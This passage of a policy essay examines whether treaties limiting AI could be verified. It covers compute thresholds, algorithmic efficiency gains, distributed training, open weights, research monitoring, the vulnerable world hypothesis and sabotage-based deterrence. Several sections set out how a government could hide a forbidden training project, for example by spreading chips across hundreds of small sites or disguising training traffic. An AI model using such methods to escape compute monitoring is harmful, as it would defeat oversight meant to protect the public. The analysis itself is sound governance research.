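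Whether 0.25 or 1.4 per cent is enough to matter depends on how quickly a secret project could use it to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the declared projects have roughly 200 times as much for it as a secret one with 500,000 H100-equivalents. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain such an advantage. If that is right, other governments would have years to find it and respond. A secret project also could not replace broken chips while inspectors control the supply. If the declared total quadrupled, the secret project's share would fall from 0.25 per cent to about 0.06.

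Comparing the secret project's computing power with the declared total could mislead, though, because the treaty would limit what the declared projects could do. Under the plan, they would pause by the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans. The secret project would only have to pass that level, and it could do so with far less computing power than the declared projects had but were not using to go further.

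One reader of *AI 2040* objected that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make even a small hidden stock of computing power dangerous. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small project would be unlikely to make such a discovery. Neither gave evidence that could settle the question, and the plan's decade of safety depends heavily on which of them is right. A third reader, who had worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more freely.

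The first reader wanted to stop scientists from publishing such discoveries and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of an efficient method, and each could run it in secret.

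## What happens as dangerous AI needs fewer resources

Tracking chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. The resources a technology needs can shrink. Uranium enrichment once took a factory the size of Oak Ridge and may now fit in a hall. That change took decades, but AI could change as much within a few years because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute (gains in algorithmic efficiency).

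### From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴

Specialists measure a training run by the number of operations it takes, meaning single additions or multiplications. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year. The time until it takes only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, is

years = log 100 / log r

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that speed, performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take 12,800 H100s, and performing 10²⁴ in the same time would take 128. Those 128 chips would draw about 190 kilowatts, almost the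 same as Habib's small centrifuge plant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a hundredfold fall | H100s needed two years from now, for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1,400 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 360 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 50 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 4 |

Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect finding one to become quite difficult below 100. Even at the slowest rate in the table, within two years this capability would therefore no longer require a site of the size they think is probably fairly easy to find.

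The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) found the threefold rate in data from 2012 to 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). They looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, and another group calculated about threefold from the falling prices of openly available models. The agreement between the three figures counts for less because one is a guess and another is based on prices.

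The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale. Its direct comparisons between models gave a very wide range of results. It also warns that a careless calculation could compound a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart into a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

MIRI's own estimates are the two highest. For each level of test performance, its researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement gives 60-fold. These figures include the later stages of training. They also measure how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which is what matters to a secret project trying to catch up. One reader in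 the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimates were too high, because newer models may have seen material close to the test questions and many now reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use.

For the following year, MIRI predicted a gain of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Across that interval, the hundredfold fall would take between ten months and more than six years. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and a secret project would have to obtain that data.

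A small project may benefit less than any of these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, some of the measured progress happened because companies kept building larger clusters. A treaty that capped training runs might then slow the efficiency gains that threaten it. The paper is some evidence for the *AI 2040* reader's claim that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, though its result rests partly on extrapolation.

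### Does an old capability still matter?

By the time a hidden project can build a model as capable as today's best, others may have much better ones. Governments could use their newer systems to find the project or defend against it, and a model that looks alarming now might by then give its owner no advantage.

This reply is good when the danger is falling behind a rival, but much weaker when the danger doesn't depend on how capable other systems are. A system that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so however capable other systems become. Better AI might speed up vaccine development, but Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep pace. They expect a period in which AI can attack networks that nobody has yet secured, even if defenders could eventually secure every important one. The reply also assumes that the leading projects keep advancing, but a treaty limiting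 AI would aim to stop or slow them.

### Many small sites

A cheat may also be able to split training across several sites. In ordinary training, chips share their adjustments to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each exchange would involve 20 gigabytes and take 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step lasted ten seconds, the chips would spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. Letting each site work alone for 100 steps between exchanges would cut that to 14 per cent. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the run may need more steps to produce an equally good model.

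Companies have shown that training a model across distant sites works on a modest scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, at sites on three continents. It reported that its chips were busy 83 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent when all the sites were in the United States. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations. One of the largest such runs publicly known trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, over the public internet. It took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

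If the method did reach that scale, photographs of buildings would be of little use. A cheat could divide 12,800 chips among 800 sites, each with 16 chips and drawing about 24 kilowatts. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered in a year, there would be a 55 per cent chance that inspectors would find at least one. But it would look like a small firm's server room, and it might contain nothing that would lead them to the other 799.

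Distributed training also makes limits on the speed of links between groups of chips less effective, because it is designed to work over slow links. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that developers might combine sites with about 5,000 chips each for a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists several possible responses in *The Closing Window* (2026). Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for a small site to hold a large model. They could lower the size threshold for monitoring, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for traffic from distributed training, but Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it. The remaining option is to leave the search to intelligence agencies.

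### When someone else has done the training

A government may not need to train a model at all, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Inspectors cannot account for model weights as they account for uranium, because a single hidden copy is enough to make more. The same is true of bacteria, but weights can be copied faster. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove it. Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued efficiency gains and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

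Compute limits would still restrict how much a government could do with the weights. A few chips can run one copy, but running thousands of copies to do research or carry out cyberattacks takes a large installation. Such limits help only if the harm requires a lot of work from the model, and helping one group with one pathogen might not.

Specialised biological models can also need little compute to train. They learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of a large part of everything people have written, so they can be much smaller. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, by a common estimate. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Someone who can predict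 a protein's shape is still a long way from making a weapon, and would need a laboratory and people with the skill to work in it. But a compute limit that catches the worrying general models will miss most specialised biological models.

### The strictest proposal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is an attempt to stay ahead of all this. It has four main limits:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
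- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments must restrict research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips.

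An owner just under the chip limit could not easily break the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴. The training limit is already below what some models near the state of the art in August 2025 had needed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to leave room for efficiency gains, but the room is small. If efficiency triples each year, a permitted run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. If it grows 16-fold each year, that would take five months. The draft therefore depends on its restrictions on research. Without them, its limits would have to keep falling until they covered home computers.

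Another weakness of the proposed agreement is that the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Governments would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services to watch each other. They also admit that finding every cluster above 16 chips would be challenging, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

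### Monitoring research

Research is harder to detect than anything else a treaty might limit. A new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and have a sudden effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at a threefold reduction per year.

One proposal is to interview researchers, track where they work and place foreign auditors in high-risk organisations. Whether this is practical depends on how many people would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the number with basic technical knowledge may run into the tens of millions. An inspectorate could interview 5,000 people a year, but the next important idea might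 come from a student it had no particular reason to interview.

Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many leading researchers without anyone noticing. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that a bomb project must be the reason. The draft agreement would remove this clue because it also bans publishing forbidden research, so everyone in the field would stop publishing at once.

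Monitoring compute helps somewhat, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs, a secret team would need a large cluster to find those methods. An unapproved method in a monitored run would also show that somebody had been doing forbidden research. But anyone may experiment on 16 chips for a week without reporting it. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but concede that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

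A ban on research would probably do more to slow it than to reveal secret projects. Most scientists obey the law, and the rest would make slower progress without journals, funding or colleagues abroad. This advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would need to recruit fewer people and inspectors would have fewer to interview.

### A race between hiding and finding

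Allison and Herzog describe nuclear proliferation as a similar race, between technologies that help a secret programme and technologies that help others to find it. Their model follows the race for ten years from 2025:

1. The ability to conceal a programme starts at 20 points and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. At first it doubles roughly every 36, 25 or 7 months, depending on how fast AI improves.
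2. The ability to detect one starts at 50 and rises in two jumps to 59. A large, early investment would produce three bigger jumps, to 82.
3. The gap between the two sets the chance of detection, which is roughly even when they are level and never falls below 10 per cent.
4. Governments start secret attempts at a combined rate of 5 per cent a year. In some versions of the model, this rises as much as fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

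The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years.

| Doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection | Large investment in detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts when hiding is easy | Large investment, more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

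Investing in detection almost removes the risk when AI improves slowly, but barely changes it when AI improves fastest, unless easier hiding also tempts more governments to try. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case, governments would do better to control the spread of the technology or reduce the reasons to want a bomb.

The results follow closely from the assumptions. In the model, 90 per cent of attempts escape detection once concealment is well ahead. If attempts occur at a constant rate of 5 per cent a year, the expected number that go undetected is close to the number of years in which concealment leads, times 5 per cent, times 90 per cent. In the fastest scenario concealment leads for about nine years, which gives 0.4. Investment fails in that scenario because the model assumes, without measurements to set either limit, that detection can rise only to 82 while concealment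 climbs towards 120. If concealment were capped at 70, the same investment would put detection back ahead in the third year.

One of the checks on the model also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their own formula, it would cut the risk by only about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90 to 85 per cent. They also support their rate of attempts partly with a count of secret programmes uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found.

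### AI on both sides

Allison and Herzog expect AI to help a secret programme mainly by replacing expertise. A general model that companies train to write software and solve scientific problems may also help less experienced staff do work that used to need specialists. If this cut a programme's staff from 1,000 to 100, then by Grimes's formula, the chance of a leak over ten years would fall from 4–89 per cent to 0.4–22 per cent. A foreign agency would also have fewer people to recruit.

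The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical. Allison and Herzog report his view that states may have trouble absorbing new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already use it, and they compare it with drones in Ukraine, where racing enthusiasts became the core of the army's drone operations. Their reply is persuasive about design work and calculation, but less so about Libya's problems, which included staff who did not come to work and equipment that stayed in its boxes. Software also does not enrich uranium, and Allison and Herzog see a limit to how much a programme can hide, partly because it still has to process physical material.

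AI also helps the people looking for violations. The test-ban organisation already uses machine learning to separate explosions from earthquakes, combining seismic, underwater, low-frequency sound and radioactivity data. Intelligence agencies use software to look for illicit purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. Programs that search heat images for nuclear sites have shown early promise, but they still perform poorly when a government disguises its activities. Better analysis could let an agency examine every industrial building in a country instead of a few hundred suspicious ones, though even a low rate of false alarms would then wrongly flag many buildings.

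In the model, concealment improves steadily, while detection improves only in occasional jumps. Allison and Herzog justify this by pointing out that inspectors got the Additional Protocol only after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, and better analysis of trade data only after the Khan network was exposed. This fairly describes how international agencies acquire powers and equipment, but it fits less well with software that an intelligence service can buy as soon as a company releases it.

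The balance may therefore differ between technologies. A uranium programme still has to obtain ore, build or buy machines and house them, so its purchases and buildings provide evidence for better analysis. Someone who copies a model's weights onto a drive and runs them on a few chips may leave no purchase or building worth noticing, which would leave very little to analyse.

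## What can be done where detection cannot be relied on

If the pessimistic argument is right about a technology, cheats will probably escape detection and do serious harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme example by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. A bomb-maker would need no plant, staff or unusual purchases, so monitors would have almost nothing to look for.

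### Easy nukes

Bostrom's argument about such a technology has six steps:

1. One person or a small group can destroy a city with materials that anyone can get.
2. The method will become known. If one government bans the research, scientists will wonder why, and some will work it out. Others will discover it abroad.
3. Some people would use the weapon even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
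4. Milder measures fail. The materials are too common to remove, threats do not deter people who are willing to die, and persuasion would have to reach nearly all of them.
5. The police therefore have to stop each attacker during the preparations, which means watching everyone all the time.
6. Every country has to do this, because attackers could work from any country that refused. Some global authority must be able to compel the unwilling.

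Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology is possible, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is not.

The claim about persuasion in the fourth step depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, which nobody knows for a weapon that does not exist yet. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which has a chance of about 5 per cent. Bostrom likewise guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

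To show what the fifth step might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost 140 dollars per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

Such a system would catch individuals, but arms control is mostly about governments, and a cheating government would control the cameras. For dangerous weapons held by states, Bostrom's answer is a global authority that orders them to disarm and sends inspectors with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary". This assumes that intrusive enough inspections would find violations. To find a technology as easy to hide as the one he imagines, inspectors would have to watch officials as closely as the system watches everyone else.

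### The price of watching everyone

The most obvious danger is tyranny. Bostrom grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by the wrong people might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He mentions a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system in advance, because they might have only hours or days to react to a dangerous discovery, but leave most of it switched off. He admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

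*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide surveillance partly because it could let a totalitarian regime make itself permanent. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against catastrophe will do more harm than good. Bostrom says he is offering one reason for surveillance, not an overall verdict, and that the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability or of the probability of permanent tyranny.

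Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want everything destroyed. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence about real people. The effect would also have to be very large to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, the number of successful attacks would still fall by 90 per cent.

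If one person in a million were a plotter able to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 of them. A system that caught 99 per cent of these plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would miss 80 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, that would mean almost 800,000 innocent prisoners. Officers could clear many of the flagged people by questioning them, but this would not help to find the 80 plotters the system missed.

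Other critics doubt that such technologies are coming. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely to appear, but he doesn't claim to know which is true. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where ordinary fires cannot burn. Until their chemistry was quite advanced, its inhabitants would have no idea that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight.

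No technology discussed so far comes close to Bostrom's case. Centrifuges need uranium and people who can keep them running, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite its money and trained scientists. Governments that cannot rely on detection therefore still have less drastic options, each suited to different conditions.

### Fewer reasons to cheat

Kemp recommends addressing the motives for wanting nuclear weapons. This approach is more promising for states than for lone attackers, because there are fewer states and their motives are often known. Bostrom similarly argues that two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have much less to fear from a weapon that favoured whoever struck first.

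A security guarantee reduces what a government can gain by cheating, so even weak verification may be enough to deter it. South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, on whose protection they depended. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and in 1991 created a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. But a guarantee works only if the government believes it, and governments considering disarmament today know what happened to Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States signed in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011, after NATO bombed his forces.

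Guarantees would probably do less to reduce the demand for AI, because governments also want it for economic growth. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China accept limited monitoring of each other's most advanced AI without limiting its capabilities. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, which could make a surprise less damaging. The bargain is most plausible while neither side is sure that a lead would last. But even limited monitoring might reveal secrets.

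### A ban that nobody checks

Governments can also keep a ban in place when they cannot verify it, as they have done with biological weapons since 1975. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to outlaw developing or producing these weapons within their own territory, so police can act against private groups even without international inspections. It also forces a government that cheats to keep its weapons secret, which prevents it from openly threatening anyone with them.

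A treaty may help governments act together once a violation is discovered. Roberts (2001) argues in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that global arms control treaties were essential to the will to impose harsh terms on Iraq in 1991. Iraq had also just invaded a neighbour and lost a war, so it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed.

The main weakness of an unverified ban, as the Soviet programme shows, is that it restrains only governments that choose to obey it. Such a ban is therefore safest when a government that obeys would lose little even if a rival cheated. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones as well. A government that thought secret AI work could give its rival a decisive lead would find an unverified ban much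 harder to accept.

### People who talk

Insiders may be the best remaining source of evidence when instruments and inspectors cannot help. Rewards make little difference to the chance of exposing a project of 50 people, so a whistleblower scheme works only if the programme has a fairly large staff. The staff must also know that the work is forbidden and have a safe way to report it. A law passed by the government that is breaking the treaty will not protect them, so they may need asylum abroad for themselves and their families.

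Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then Russian chemical weapons programme, had no such protection. In 1992 he made public that the programme had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The authorities arrested him and put him on trial, but dropped the case in 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, banned the agents under its general definition but did not list them. Its members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

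### Defences and early restrictions

A defence can work without anyone finding the violator. If a vaccine protects most of a population against a germ, a hidden stock of the germ is much less useful. Nielsen observes that whether a disease can cause a catastrophe depends partly on people's existing immunity, so a dangerous discovery can become less dangerous.

Defences help only if they are ready in time and if building them is not much harder than improving the weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage with both biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A new pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or decades.

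Bostrom recommends trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, for example by improving monitoring of disease outbreaks while discouraging work on enriching uranium with lasers. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests exploring a tax on the harms caused by AI, though he notes that harms in the distant future would be hard to price.

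The remaining option is to restrict an essential input while it is still expensive and only a few suppliers make it. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers do not buy their own synthesis machines. He also proposes screening laboratory staff more closely during the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists can use it. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues applies the same idea to chips.

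Such restrictions have to come early. Nuclear exporters drew up their trigger list in the 1970s, when, by Kemp's account, many countries were already becoming able to build a basic centrifuge without imports. But before a technology has done any harm, governments have little reason to accept the burden of restricting it, and they may not know which technology to restrict. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, much as strategy games show players which inventions lead to which. He accepts that this would be hard but thinks sceptics should have to show it is impossible. A detailed map would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

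Early restrictions may only delay a technology's development. For example, a limit on large AI clusters loses its value as training gets cheaper, unless governments keep lowering it. The delay is still useful if governments use it to build defences or improve relations.

### After detection, what?

Sometimes other governments find a violation but do little about it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, argued in a 1960 study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a January 1961 article, he asked what should follow detection.

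Iklé distinguished between military responses that restore the situation before the treaty and responses that leave the violator worse off. Restoration is a weak deterrent. If other states only resume building the weapons they had given up, a violator that is caught is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, and it may gain if nobody notices. The loss in the simple deterrence formula is then zero, so the threat would deter only if detection were certain. Iklé therefore thought the injured states had to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a renewed arms race. He expected them to find this difficult, and he put little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly.

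Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, and the others may not want to take on the burden of enforcement. He notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq.

The response to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty was weak, although American officials had little doubt about the violation. In July 2014 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing titled *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty: After Detection—What?* (2014), and later that month the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the charge, and the United States did not publicly name the missile for more than three years. In *After the INF Treaty*, Ryan (2017) expected the treaty to collapse and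 thought the United States was itself close to violating it. By the time the United States left the treaty in August 2019, American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile.

In Iklé's terms, leaving the treaty was a restoration. Both countries could now legally build such missiles, but Russia had started years earlier. Vladimir Putin had complained about the treaty since 2007, so ending it did little to punish Russia.

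James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued against retaliating by abandoning treaties. He wanted the United States to improve its ability to detect and track cruise missiles over Eastern Europe, which would have made the Russian missile less useful whether or not Russia ever admitted the violation.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a harsher response for AI that needs no treaty. They argue that a government cannot tolerate a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and if every government expects this, none has much reason to attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction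 (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

They list possible actions in order of severity:

1. Spies learn what the rival is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The conflict widens to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

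They think the target would find it hard to protect itself. A large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

The advantage of sabotage over an agreement is speed. The saboteur does not need to persuade the Security Council or wait for inspectors, which leaves more time for detection. But the saboteur still has to find the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium on AI development as toothless because nobody can verify it, yet their own proposal needs much of the same information. A government has to know that a dangerous project exists, where it is and roughly how far it has got.

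Hendrycks and colleagues expect to get information about AI development from spies, hacked phones and satellites, and say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is too confident, because an operator can move into an existing factory building. If a dangerous training run came to need only a hundred chips, there might be no large site to find. They hope AI systems could then carry out inspections without revealing secrets, but inspectors, whether human or AI, would still need to know which building to visit.

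Secrecy is also a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they favour covert attacks that the victim might mistake for ordinary faults. Such an attack may delay a project without deterring anyone. An open attack makes the threat clearer but risks retaliation. If the intelligence is wrong, the attack may also destroy a harmless commercial data centre, as American missiles may have destroyed a harmless drug factory at Al-Shifa.

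Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. By a common estimate, it broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. The attackers also knew exactly where the plant was and what equipment it used, which saboteurs would not know about a hidden AI project.

Attacks can also make later projects harder to find. Iraq began a secret enrichment programme after the bombing of Osirak, though the timing alone does not prove that the bombing caused it. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025.
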